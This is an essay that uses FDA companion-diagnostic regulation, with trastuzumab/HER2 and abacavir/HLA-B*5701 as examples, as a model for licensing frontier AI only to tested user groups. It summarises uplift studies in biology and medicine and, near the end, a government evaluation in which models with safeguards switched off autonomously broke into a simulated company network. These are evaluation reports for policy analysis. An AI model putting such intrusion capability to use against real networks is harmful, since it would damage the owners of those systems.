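# Companion Diagnostics as a Model for Licensing Frontier AI to Tested User Groups

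## How a drug is approved together with a test

Trastuzumab (brand name Herceptin) is a drug for breast and stomach cancers whose cells carry unusually large amounts of the protein HER2. Doctors need a laboratory test to detect HER2, and the drug's approved labelling restricts it to patients whose tumours test positive. Regulators call such a test a companion diagnostic, meaning that its result is essential for using a particular drug safely and effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the country, reviews the drug and the test together. A government could in principle license a very capable AI system in the same way, allowing its supply only to users who pass a test. Whether this would work for AI depends a good deal on how the system works in medicine, where it is looser in some places than it first appears.

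### Trastuzumab and HER2

HER2 is a protein on the surface of cells that passes on signals to grow. In 15 to 20 per cent of breast cancers, the cells have extra copies of the HER2 gene and make far too much of the protein. Trastuzumab is an antibody that attaches to HER2, so it has little to act on in a tumour with little HER2.

Laboratories measure HER2 in two ways. In immunohistochemistry, or tissue staining, a pathologist treats a thin slice of the tumour with an antibody that makes the HER2 protein visible, then scores the strength of the stain from 0 to 3+. In situ hybridisation uses a labelled strand of genetic material that binds to the HER2 gene in the cell nucleus, and a reader counts the signals. Many laboratories stain first and use hybridisation when the score is 2+, which is ambiguous.

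The FDA gave its reasons for tying the drug to the test in FDA's *In Vitro Companion Diagnostic Devices* (2014), its main guidance on the subject. Trastuzumab lacks effectiveness in HER2-negative patients, and it can cause severe adverse effects, of which damage to the heart is the best known. The agency also counts as an avoidable risk the benefit that a patient loses by not getting a different drug. For someone with advanced cancer, months on a useless treatment are a harm even if the treatment itself does nothing. HER2 is therefore a predictive marker, a measurable trait that shows how much a product will help or harm the person who has it. (How researchers establish that a trait really is predictive is a question about the design of trials.)

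The FDA approved the first staining test for HER2, the HercepTest made by the Danish company Dako, on 25 September 1998 (Gayed, 2026, *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests*), and approved trastuzumab the same day. Genentech, the drug's developer, had chosen the patients for its trials with a different laboratory assay, so Dako had to show that the kit it would sell to doctors sorted tumours in much the same way.

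### The definition

The FDA issued its guidance sixteen years after that first pair. It defines a companion diagnostic as a test performed on samples outside the body that provides information "essential for the safe and effective use of a corresponding therapeutic product". The labelling of both products has to stipulate the use of the test, and so does the labelling of any generic copy of the drug. The FDA lists four purposes for which a test might be essential:

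- to identify the patients most likely to benefit from the drug;
- to identify patients at increased risk of serious adverse reactions to it;
- to monitor the response to treatment, so that doctors can adjust the dose or schedule or stop the drug;
- to identify patients who belong to the population in which researchers have adequately studied the drug and found it safe and effective, when too little information exists about anyone else.

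Trastuzumab falls under the first purpose. The fourth differs from the others because it requires only that too little is known about the drug's effects on people outside the group, not evidence that it fails or harms them. The FDA's shorter web page, *Companion Diagnostics*, lists only the first three.

A test counts as "essential" when the drug's labelling requires it. Tests that the labelling only suggests do not qualify, and neither do routine measurements such as serum creatinine, which doctors use to monitor the kidneys during many kinds of treatment. The definition is slightly circular, because the labelling requires a test when the FDA has judged it essential. The decision therefore depends on how the FDA interprets the trial data.

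### From trial to approval

A company with a promising drug and a suspected marker can develop a test itself, work with a diagnostics firm, or adapt a test already on the market. The FDA wants the test developed alongside the drug, since the drug's trials are the best source of evidence on whether the test picks out the right patients, and one trial can serve both products. If investigators use an unapproved test to decide who enters a trial or which treatment a patient gets, the agency generally treats that test as a significant-risk device. The test's sponsor must then follow the rules for experimental devices as well as those for the experimental drug.

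The sponsors then file separate applications. The drug application goes to the FDA's centre for drugs or its centre for biological products, and the test application goes to whichever centre handles the test under device law. The agency insists on two applications even where it could treat the drug and the test as a combined product, but its offices review the test in the context of the drug. They check whether the test could fail analytically, by measuring the protein wrongly, or clinically, by measuring it correctly but still missing the patients who are at risk.

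If the FDA finds that a test is essential to a new drug, or to a new use of an old one, it generally will not approve the drug for that use until the test has its own approval or clearance. (Clearance is a less demanding form of permission for devices.) When both products are ready, the agency intends to issue both decisions at once. A drug company therefore depends on the diagnostics firm, because a late or inaccurate test can delay the drug's approval.

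The FDA published the rule as guidance, which binds neither companies nor the agency, and the word "generally" leaves room for discretion. The requirements underlying it are legally binding. A company may not market a new drug without approval, and if studies have shown a drug to be safe and effective only in a group that a test identifies, federal regulations require the labelling to define that group.

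The FDA describes two situations in which it may approve a drug or a change to its labelling before the accompanying test is approved. The first is a new drug for a serious or life-threatening condition that has no satisfactory alternative treatment. The second is a drug already on sale whose labelling has to change because of a serious safety problem, such as a dangerous reaction in people with a certain gene variant. Delaying the warning until a test is approved would leave those people at risk. In both situations, the agency may go ahead if the benefits are so pronounced that they outweigh the risks of having no approved test. It expects a test to follow and considers whether patients need extra protection in the meantime.

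Pembrolizumab, which helps the immune system attack tumours, is an example of a drug approved before its companion test. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2017 for solid tumours with high microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, when no companion test for that use had been approved. Full approval followed in March 2023, and the FDA has continued to approve tests since. OncLive's *FDA Approves Companion Diagnostic for Pembrolizumab in MSI-H Solid Tumors* (2026) reported that the OncoMate MSI Dx Analysis System was approved in November 2026.

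A newcomer like OncoMate can be used with an established drug because the FDA wants drug labelling to call for an FDA-approved or cleared test of a certain type, not one manufacturer's product. If the labelling named a product, the maker of the first test would control access to the drug.

The test's labelling is more specific, and must name the drug or drugs the test is approved for, or a class of drugs if the evidence supports that. To make an existing HER2 test a companion to a new HER2 drug, the test's maker has to go back to the agency with data. Roche (2026) announced in August that two of its existing HER2 tests had been approved for expanded use, to identify patients with stomach or gullet cancer who might be eligible for a newer drug, Ziihera.

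### Who applies the rule

After the FDA approves the products and their labelling, it has little to do with individual patients. Other people and organisations apply the test and decide who gets the drug. A laboratory runs the test, a pathologist interprets it, and the prescriber reads the report and decides on treatment. The insurer decides whether to pay, often after asking for the test result. Because these drugs are so expensive, a refusal to pay can mean the patient doesn't get the drug. Insurers also influence which tests laboratories offer. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, automatically covers gene-sequencing tests in cancer that the FDA has cleared or approved as companion diagnostics, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Big News* (2025).

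A US doctor may still lawfully give trastuzumab to a patient with a negative HER2 test, because doctors may prescribe an approved drug off-label, meaning for a purpose or patient outside its approved labelling. The FDA regulates what companies sell and what they claim for it, and leaves the practice of medicine largely to the states and the profession. A doctor who ignored the test result might face an insurer's refusal to pay, questions from the hospital or a malpractice suit, but would not have broken the terms of the drug's approval. The manufacturer, however, may not promote the drug for such patients.

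Laboratories have leeway too. Drug labels call for an FDA-approved or cleared test, but many US laboratories run tests they developed themselves, which the FDA has never reviewed. The FDA tried to regulate these tests as devices, but a federal court struck down the rule in March 2025 and the agency formally withdrew it in September (AgencyIQ, *Industry comments on downclassifying cancer tests*, 2026). The companion diagnostic therefore limits what the FDA has approved and what companies may advertise, and it strongly influences who gets the drug, but nobody has to see a positive result before supplying it.

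When the FDA does want a check at the point of supply, it uses a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that can restrict how doctors prescribe and pharmacies dispense a risky drug. Some of these programmes only provide information. The strictest require doctors and pharmacies to be certified and patients to enrol, and they forbid pharmacists to dispense the drug without evidence, which may include a laboratory result, that the patient meets the conditions. Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, has a programme like this, and clozapine, an antipsychotic that can destroy white blood cells, had one until 2025.

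The companion diagnostic rules cover the quality of a test and its place in the labelling. A strict REMS, which can be used alongside them, sets out who must check before the drug is dispensed. The FDA mentions a REMS as one of the protections it might add when it approves a drug before the matching test is ready.

### Tests that help but are not required

Some tests, which the industry calls complementary diagnostics, appear in a drug's labelling without being a condition of its use. A doctor can still prescribe the drug within its labelling after a negative result. The Personalized Medicine Coalition (2026), a US advocacy group, said in comments to the FDA that these tests help doctors understand the response rates or overall survival of the patients for whom the drug is indicated.

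The same marker can be used in a companion test for one drug and a complementary test for another. In October 2015 the FDA approved pembrolizumab for certain lung cancers only where a companion test found the protein PD-L1. In the same month it extended the approval of nivolumab, a rival drug with a very similar mechanism, to more lung cancer patients whatever their PD-L1 level, with a complementary test to inform the choice. The labels differed because the two companies had designed their trials differently. FDA's *Immunology and Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Nucleic Acid-Based Test Systems* (2025) attributes the distinction between companion and complementary tests to data from the drug's clinical development and to how the drug is labelled. A single device can be a companion for one purpose and complementary for another.

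### How accurate a test has to be

Wrong test results harm patients by leading doctors to withhold a drug that would have worked or give one that will not. Three measures describe a test's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a trait whom the test correctly identifies. Specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it correctly clears. Positive predictive value is the share of people with a positive result who have the trait. The counts below are invented and describe 1,000 breast cancer patients, 200 of whom have HER2-positive tumours.

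| | HER2-positive tumour | HER2-negative tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Test negative | 20 | 760 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The test's sensitivity is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent, its specificity is 760 out of 800, or 95 per cent, and its positive predictive value is 180 out of 220, or about 82 per cent. If doctors follow the test, 20 patients go without a drug that might have helped them, and 40 take it and face its risks with little prospect of benefit.

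Sensitivity and specificity describe how the test performs on people with and without the trait. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the trait is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a population where only 20 people in 1,000 have the trait, the same test correctly flags 18 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 people. Only 18 of the 67 positive results are right, so the positive predictive value has dropped to about 27 per cent because the trait is rarer, even though the test has not changed.

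Most markers vary by degree, so test makers have to choose a cut-off for a positive result. A lower cut-off catches more of the people who have the trait but also wrongly flags more of those who do not. The FDA asks test makers to justify their cut-off and to show that the test gives consistent results on specimens close to it, where two competent readers are most likely to disagree. Measuring a marker accurately does not guarantee that it will predict whether a patient responds to the drug. For example, some HER2-positive tumours do not respond to trastuzumab.

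### Looser oversight as the tests matured

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and reporting. Class II devices also need special controls written for their type, and their makers usually file a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Any type of device that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically. Companion diagnostics were put in class III under this rule, without an FDA finding that they were as dangerous as devices such as heart valves. In its 2014 guidance, the FDA still expected most of them to be class III.

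That expectation no longer holds. In January 2024 the FDA announced that it planned to move most class III laboratory tests into class II, and it has been working through the cancer tests one technique at a time.

FDA reclassified hybridisation tests first. *Hematology and Pathology Devices; Reclassification of In Situ Hybridization Test Systems* (2026), a final order published on 17 August 2026 and effective thirty days later, moved hybridisation tests for use with approved cancer drugs into class II. The agency relied partly on data from earlier approvals, which the law lets it reuse after six years, and concluded that special controls could deal with the main danger, a false result that leads to the wrong treatment. It also expects more manufacturers to enter the market. Fewer than five commenters responded to the proposal, all in favour.

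The special controls require a maker to explain its test's cut-off, show that results are consistent across readers, reagent batches and instruments, supply clinical data from specimens that represent the intended patients, and keep the test's labelling consistent with the drug's. After the comments, the FDA agreed to accept surrogate samples as a supplement where suitable, because specimens of rare cancers can be hard to obtain, and dropped a separate requirement for data on how long reagents stay stable. Tests that are already approved stay on the market without a new application, but a significant change to one now requires a 510(k).

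A broader proposal from November 2025 covers tests that read DNA or RNA through amplification or sequencing. The FDA approved the first such test for a cancer drug in August 2011, to find melanoma patients who might benefit from vemurafenib because they have a particular mutation in the BRAF gene. The FDA now proposes to put both companion and complementary tests of this kind in class II because it considers their risks the same or similar. It cites long experience with the technology and no significant safety signals since the tests reached the market.

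AgencyIQ's review of the comments found that companies largely welcomed the idea, but nearly all asked what evidence the special controls would require. Several also objected that the change would rule out conditional approvals. Under premarket approval, the FDA can approve a test while a question remains open and require a follow-up study as a condition, but the lighter 510(k) route has no such option. One law firm worried about staffing, because the higher fees for class III help pay for reviewers.

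The nucleic-acid proposal was apparently still pending in mid-November 2026. *FDA is Really Doing It* (2026), a post generated with ChatGPT on the blog Discoveries in Health Policy, reported in early September that the FDA's table of reclassifications showed no final action on the proposal. On 14 November, the investment writer Gayed wrote that the last reclassification in the series took 432 days from proposal to final order, exactly as long as the hybridisation tests took.

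The FDA turned last to tissue staining, the technique behind the HercepTest. On 12 November 2026 it proposed to move staining tests for use with approved cancer drugs into class II, with comments due by 11 January 2027. The application fee would fall from $636,732 to $28,653. According to Gayed, the proposal went further than the industry had asked, since Ventana, a Roche subsidiary and one of the two dominant makers, had petitioned only for the PD-L1 tests. The safety record looks good. Since 1998 the FDA has approved 22 original applications and about 270 supplements for such tests, with 48 adverse-event reports and 11 recalls, none in the most serious category.

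Those counts may be too low, because a false HER2 result is seldom noticed. When a patient wrongly goes without trastuzumab and the cancer spreads, the case looks like any other in which cancer has spread, and nobody files a report. The stronger argument for the change is that the FDA has decades of experience with these techniques and can now specify what a good test has to show.

All three measures leave the link between drug and test in place. A new staining, hybridisation or sequencing test would still need the FDA's clearance before sale, and the agency has not withdrawn its policy of holding back a drug whose essential test is not ready. Drug control of this kind is the best-known example of approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged required tests of it. Such regulation might extend to frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable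 general-purpose AI models together with the safeguards and products around them.

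## When effects differ between groups of users

The FDA limits trastuzumab to HER2-positive patients because the drug helps them far more than it helps anyone else. Licensing an AI system to a defined group of users would require a similar trait, one where access does markedly more good, or less harm, for people who have it than for people who lack it. Many traits correlate with how people fare, but far fewer change how a particular product affects them, and researchers can distinguish the two only with certain kinds of study.

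### Predictive and prognostic markers

A predictive marker such as HER2 differs from a prognostic marker, which indicates how a patient is likely to fare whatever the treatment. For example, breast cancer patients whose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes tend to do worse than other patients with any drug or none.

Researchers separate the two by comparing treatment effects. The effect of a treatment in a group of patients is the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. A marker is predictive if the effect in marker-positive people differs from the effect in marker-negative people, and statisticians call that difference the interaction between treatment and marker:

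interaction = (treated positives − untreated positives) − (treated negatives − untreated negatives)

The figures below are invented and give the share of patients alive after five years.

| | Treated | Untreated | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker A present | 50% | 40% | +10 points |
| Marker A absent | 80% | 70% | +10 points |
| Marker B present | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Marker B absent | 62% | 60% | +2 points |

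Marker A is purely prognostic. People who have it are 30 percentage points less likely to survive, with or without treatment, and the treatment raises everyone's chance of survival by 10 points, so the interaction is zero. Marker B has an interaction of 28 points, meaning that the treatment's effect differs by that much between people with and without the marker. Someone who saw only the treated patients would probably pick the wrong marker, because survival in that group differs by 30 points between people with and without marker A, but by only 8 points for marker B.

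*Predictors of Benefit from Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors in Urothelial Carcinoma*, a review of immunotherapy for bladder cancer, attributes much of the confusion in its field to mixing up prognostic and predictive markers. If a trial had no comparison group, a high response rate among marker-positive patients does not show that the marker predicts benefit from immunotherapy, because patients with a good prognosis also respond better to chemotherapy.

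A marker can also indicate both a patient's outlook and their likely response to a drug. FDA's *Principles for Codevelopment of an In Vitro Companion Diagnostic Device* (2016), a draft guidance, uses HER2 as an example. Patients whose tumours make too much HER2 have a worse outlook than other breast cancer patients, but are more likely to respond to trastuzumab. If researchers had given the drug to everyone and compared patients with and without the marker, the worse outlook could have hidden some or all of the benefit.

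### Relative and absolute effects

Whether an interaction exists can depend on how researchers measure the effect. Cancer trials often use the hazard, which is the rate at which an event such as death occurs among people who have not yet had it. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* describes the usual model:

hazard = h₀ × exp(b₁ × treatment + b₂ × marker + b₃ × treatment × marker)

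Treatment and marker each take the value 1 or 0, and h₀ is the hazard for an untreated person without the marker. The coefficient b₂ measures the marker's prognostic effect, which is how it changes the hazard in untreated people. The treatment multiplies the hazard by exp(b₁) in marker-negative people and by exp(b₁ + b₃) in marker-positive people. An interaction test in this model tests whether b₃ differs from zero. If b₃ is zero, the treatment changes the hazard by the same proportion in both groups.

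The same proportional reduction in risk can still help very different numbers of people. If a treatment halves the risk that a cancer returns, it lowers a 40 per cent risk by 20 percentage points and a 10 per cent risk by 5. There is no interaction on the relative scale, but doctors have a much stronger reason to treat the patient at higher risk. Cuzick (2018), in *Prognosis vs Treatment Interaction*, argued on these grounds that researchers are wrong to require an interaction before they use a marker to decide who needs treatment. Cuzick wrote that prognosis is often more important than interaction for drugs that do not act on a specific molecular target.

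Cuzick's argument concerns benefits, but it also applies to harms. If a chatbot raised every user's risk of a mental health crisis by a fifth, it would cause 20 extra crises among 1,000 people whose risk was already 10 per cent, but only 0.2 among 1,000 people whose risk was 0.1 per cent. A regulator could reasonably treat the two groups differently even though the relative effect was the same. So a trait that only indicates a user's baseline risk may still be useful to a licensing authority, provided that the product does increase that risk.

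Refusing someone a product altogether needs a stronger case. *Cox proportional hazards regression in small studies of predictive biomarkers* distinguishes a quantitative interaction, in which the size of the effect differs between groups, from a qualitative one, in which the better option differs between groups. It holds that only a qualitative interaction can guide the choice of treatment. If everyone benefits but one group benefits less, keeping the product from that group makes its members worse off, unless some other harm outweighs the benefit. In the table, people without marker B gain 2 points from the treatment, and a serious side effect could easily cancel that.

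### What different trials can show

The simplest trial of a marker enrols only people who have it and randomly assigns them to the new treatment or a comparison treatment. This shows whether the treatment works in that group but, as FDA's draft notes, not whether it would also work in marker-negative patients or whether the test's cut-off is in the right place. The agency does not rule this design out, but it wants persuasive evidence beforehand, for example from laboratory work or trials of similar drugs, that marker-negative patients have little to gain.

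A stratified trial enrols both marker-positive and marker-negative patients and randomises within each group. This fills all four cells of a table like the one above, so investigators can estimate the interaction directly and separate a marker's predictive value from its prognostic value. FDA calls it the most informative design. Investigators need not enrol every marker-negative volunteer, and they can stop enrolling that group early if the treatment appears useless or harmful there. If researchers did not consider the marker in time to stratify by it, they can sometimes test stored samples from the finished trial, but the agency wants them to plan the analysis before anyone sees the outcomes and to have test results for a very large proportion of the participants.

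Errors in the test distort all of these estimates. False positives add people who cannot benefit in the same way to the marker-positive group, so the treatment looks weaker than it is. False negatives make the group that could benefit look smaller than it is. Doctors cause a related problem when they refer only patients they expect to test positive, because the trial's participants then no longer resemble the people who will take the test in ordinary practice.

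Stratified trials are also expensive. Suppose that a trial estimates the average effect of a treatment with variance V. If half the participants have the marker, each group's effect rests on half as many people and has variance 2V, and the difference between the two effects has variance 4V. The standard error is therefore twice as large, and investigators need four times as many participants to estimate the interaction as precisely as the average effect. More generally, if a share p of the participants has the marker, and outcomes are about equally variable in both groups, then:

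variance of the interaction = V/p + V/(1 − p) = V ÷ [p(1 − p)]

For a trait that 1 person in 100 has, the variance is about 101V. Researchers usually reduce it by deliberately recruiting people with the trait until they make up a decent share of the trial, which works only if researchers can find them.

A third approach is to randomise the testing itself. Investigators test half of the participants and treat them according to the result, and treat the other half without testing them. This measures the effect of the testing policy in practice, including any mistakes in applying it. Most participants would get the same treatment with or without the test, so the difference between the arms comes from the minority whose treatment the test changes, and the trial has to be large to detect it. On its own, the comparison doesn't show how the treatment would have affected the people the test excluded.

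### Trastuzumab: a trial of positives only

The main trial behind trastuzumab's approval, reported in *Use of chemotherapy plus a monoclonal antibody against HER2* (Slamon and colleagues, 2001), enrolled only women whose tumours overexpressed HER2. It randomly assigned 234 women with metastatic breast cancer to chemotherapy alone and 235 to chemotherapy plus trastuzumab. The cancer took a median of 7.4 months to progress in the trastuzumab group, compared with 4.6 months in the chemotherapy-only group. Half of the trastuzumab group responded to treatment, compared with 32 per cent of the chemotherapy-only group, and median survival was 25.1 months compared with 20.3.

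Heart problems occurred in 27 per cent of the women who took trastuzumab with an anthracycline, an older type of chemotherapy that can itself damage the heart, and in 8 per cent of those who took the same chemotherapy without trastuzumab. Women with HER2-positive cancer had a substantial benefit to weigh against that risk.

The trial provided no evidence about HER2-negative women because none took part. The case for excluding them rested on the drug's mechanism, which no large trial checked until 2020. Fehrenbacher and colleagues gave chemotherapy, with or without trastuzumab, to 3,270 women with early breast cancer and low levels of HER2. After five years, 89.8 per cent of the women who received trastuzumab were alive and free of invasive disease, compared with 89.2 per cent of those who received chemotherapy alone.

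Outcomes also differed among women in the HER2-positive group, and this helped doctors use the test. According to FDA's draft, patients with a staining score of 2+ were less likely to do well than those with a clear 3+, and readers had trouble telling 2+ from adjacent scores. Laboratories therefore follow up a 2+ score with hybridisation.

### Abacavir: a trial of the testing policy

The HIV drug abacavir causes a hypersensitivity reaction in some patients during the first six weeks of treatment, with fever, rash and stomach symptoms. Patients who react have to stop at once and never take the drug again, because a second exposure can kill them. In 2002 two research groups reported that these patients often carried a gene variant called HLA-B\*5701. Later studies found the same link, but most were small or retrospective, and few doctors began testing for it.

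*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) settled the question with PREDICT-1, a trial funded by the drug's manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. The trial enrolled 1,956 patients at 265 centres in 19 countries. A randomly chosen 980 had the genetic test before treatment, and those who carried the variant did not get abacavir. The other 976 received the drug as usual, and the investigators tested their stored blood samples only at the end. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was in which group.

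The doctors' diagnoses alone would have included false positives, because many HIV patients develop a fever or a rash for other reasons. In earlier blinded trials, doctors had diagnosed an abacavir reaction in 2 to 7 per cent of patients who were not taking abacavir. The investigators therefore followed each diagnosis with a skin patch test, which shows whether the immune system has reacted to the drug.

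| | Tested before treatment | Not tested before treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction diagnosed by a doctor | 27 of 803 (3.4%) | 66 of 847 (7.8%) |
| Reaction confirmed by patch test | 0 of 802 | 23 of 842 (2.7%) |

Because the investigators had kept blood from the untested group, they could also measure how well the marker predicted reactions. Of the 48 carriers in that group who took abacavir and could be assessed, 23 had a confirmed reaction, while none of the 794 non-carriers did. Nobody can have a confirmed reaction to abacavir without taking it, so the untreated risk is zero in both groups and the interaction is 48 percentage points. The marker's sensitivity was 100 per cent and its positive predictive value was 48 per cent. The variant seems to be necessary for the reaction but not sufficient, and about half the carriers whom doctors now turn away could have taken the drug safely. Using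 the doctors' diagnoses, Mallal and colleagues estimated that screening 100 patients prevents about four diagnosed reactions and denies the drug to two people who would have tolerated it. The trial did not compare how the excluded carriers fared on other drugs.

Counting the doctors' diagnoses instead lowers sensitivity from 100 per cent to 45 per cent, because 36 of the 66 diagnosed patients did not carry the variant. Most of those diagnoses were probably wrong. The same problem had misled earlier researchers about black patients, few of whom carry the variant. *Pharmacogenomics of antibacterial and antiviral therapies*, a review, describes a study of 78 black participants that found a sensitivity of only 8 to 16 per cent. Mallal and colleagues attributed such results to false diagnoses and pointed to a later American study that counted only confirmed reactions and found 100 per cent sensitivity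 in both black and white patients. A good marker can look useless when researchers measure the outcome badly, and few harms from AI can be confirmed by a test as decisive as a patch test.

### Which user traits change the effect of AI

In a comparable study of AI, the treatment would be access to the system, the comparison would be whatever people use without it, and the marker would be a trait of the user. Researchers have run a number of such experiments since 2022, mostly to find out whether AI helps on average, though some also looked for differences between users. The age of the models matters a great deal when interpreting the results, because a trait that made a difference with a weak model may make none with a strong one.

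Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the study closest to a licensing authority's concerns, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks, including growing cells and assembling DNA, that together model the dual-use procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

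Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. More AI users succeeded at growing cells, 69 per cent against 55 per cent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the individual steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

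Hong and colleagues tested for interactions only on the cell-growing task, because too few people finished the others. None of prior biology experience, prior experience with language models or non-verbal reasoning significantly changed the effect of AI. Reasoning ability probably isn't predictive, though it could look as if it mattered less with AI, because its link with success was statistically significant only in the internet group. A higher reasoning score went with nearly double the odds of success in that group (an odds ratio of 1.95), but the odds ratio in the AI group was almost the same, at 1.84, and the formal test found no significant difference between them (P = 0.90). Reasoning ability seems to have helped people whichever tools they had, which makes it prognostic rather than predictive.

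These null results are weak evidence that user traits don't matter. An interaction would have had to be about twice as large as the average effect to be detected as clearly, and the average effect was itself hard to distinguish from chance. Most participants also had little experience in biology, the trait of most interest. On a 30-point scale of that experience, 84 per cent scored 10 or less, so the trial cannot show whether AI would have helped trained biologists more. Hong and colleagues suspect that it would, because experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next. Their participants often could not, and the models frequently supplied incorrect sequences for the DNA task.

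Lay people had similar trouble using chatbots for medical decisions. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 people to read medical scenarios and say what the condition might be and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the comparison group, any source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the comparison group. The main result is an average over all participants, so it doesn't show whether the chatbots helped some kinds of lay user. It does suggest that what the user contributes to the conversation can matter more than the model's medical knowledge.

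Research on loneliness comes closer to identifying a trait that might justify restricting access. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people used a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o. The researchers randomised participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached tended to be lonelier. The trial can show whether a voice affects people differently from text, but it cannot establish attachment as a predictive marker for harm from chatbots, because every participant had one. People who attach strongly to others might have ended the month lonelier than other participants even without a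 chatbot, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

The best evidence that effects differ between groups of users comes from the workplace. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced, in stages, an assistant built on a GPT-3 model. It compared agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, which is a weaker design than randomisation. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, whereas the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 758 management consultants and GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had scored below average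 improved by 43 per cent over their own earlier scores, and those above average by 17 per cent. Some of that gap may be regression to the mean, since people who do badly on one test tend to do better on the next with or without help.

Both workplace studies compared users by skill and found that novices gained more. Hong and colleagues expect experts to gain more in the laboratory. Both can be true, because the tasks differ. An assistant that suggests good replies to support agents passes on what the best agents already know, and a novice can use the suggestions as they stand. A partly wrong laboratory protocol is useful mainly to someone who can spot the error. Which group gains more therefore depends on how reliable the model is at the task, and reliability changes with every release. HER2-positive tumours will respond to trastuzumab in twenty years much as they do now, but a regulator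 who had licensed an AI system by user skill in 2023 would have needed to recheck the basis for the rule within a year or two.

Most of these interactions are also quantitative. Novice support agents gained more than experts, and the quality of the top agents' work fell slightly. An employer might consider this when deciding who gets the tool first, but it does not justify forbidding anyone to use it.

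### When the model needs no skilled user

For some tasks, user skill may stop limiting what people can do with AI. A novice who works with a chatbot has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the steps. If a model can do the whole task, the user only has to give the instruction, and an expert and a novice get about the same result.

This has gone furthest in computer intrusion. In December 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no planted weakness. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time, and no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, poorly defended network until April. OpenAI already defines its highest level of cyber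 risk partly by what a model can do "without human intervention", a criterion that doesn't depend on the user's ability.

Skill is still a predictive marker in these circumstances, because it predicts who gains most from the system, but it no longer identifies a group that could safely have it. Suppose that an expert can break into a certain kind of network in 40 per cent of attempts and a novice in 1 per cent, and that a model succeeds in 90 per cent for either of them. Access adds 50 points for the expert and 89 for the novice, so the interaction between skill and access is large, and the novice now gains more. But both end up equally able to do damage. Licensing only experts would leave them with the dangerous capability, and licensing only novices would be absurd.

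The evidence for full autonomy is strong but has limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so its results do not describe the products the public uses, and the simulated network had no active defenders. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of one of the two models, found that the model succeeded on 39 per cent of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17 per cent for the earlier model. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. A skilled attacker may still add something against the best-defended targets.

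Skill also matters more where the work is physical. The novices in Hong's laboratory had to keep cells alive themselves, so better advice would have solved only part of their problem. A trial with the models of late 2026 might well find a larger effect, especially on the DNA task, where the models' errors held people back. The argument is even weaker for harm to the users themselves. The models Bean and colleagues tested could almost always name the condition from a complete description, but a patient still has to report the right symptoms and act on the advice.

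For deliberate misuse of software, the remaining traits are intent and authorisation. A security tester hired by a company to attack its network and a criminal attacking the same network may type identical requests and receive identical help, but they differ in what they mean to do with the result and in whether the owner has agreed. Intent is a trait of the person, though it can change, while authorisation also depends on the target, so the same tester can have it for one company's network and lack it for the next.

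If a gatekeeper could observe these traits, they would show the qualitative interaction that the workplace studies lack, because access would do good in one group and serious harm in the other. Like HLA-B\*5701, ill intent is necessary for the harm but not sufficient, since many people who would like to break into a network never try. The evidence differs, however. Mallal and colleagues could give abacavir to carriers because doctors then routinely prescribed it without testing. No ethics board would let researchers randomly assign would-be attackers to receive an unrestricted model and compare how many break-ins followed, so the case for intent as a marker rests on reasoning about how misuse happens and on records of past attacks.

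## What a licence tied to a user test would contain

A licence could use authorisation, or another trait of the user, much as the FDA uses HER2. Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed modelling an AI licence on companion diagnostics, though several people have proposed parts of the idea. The licence below combines those proposals with drug law.

### The nearest proposals

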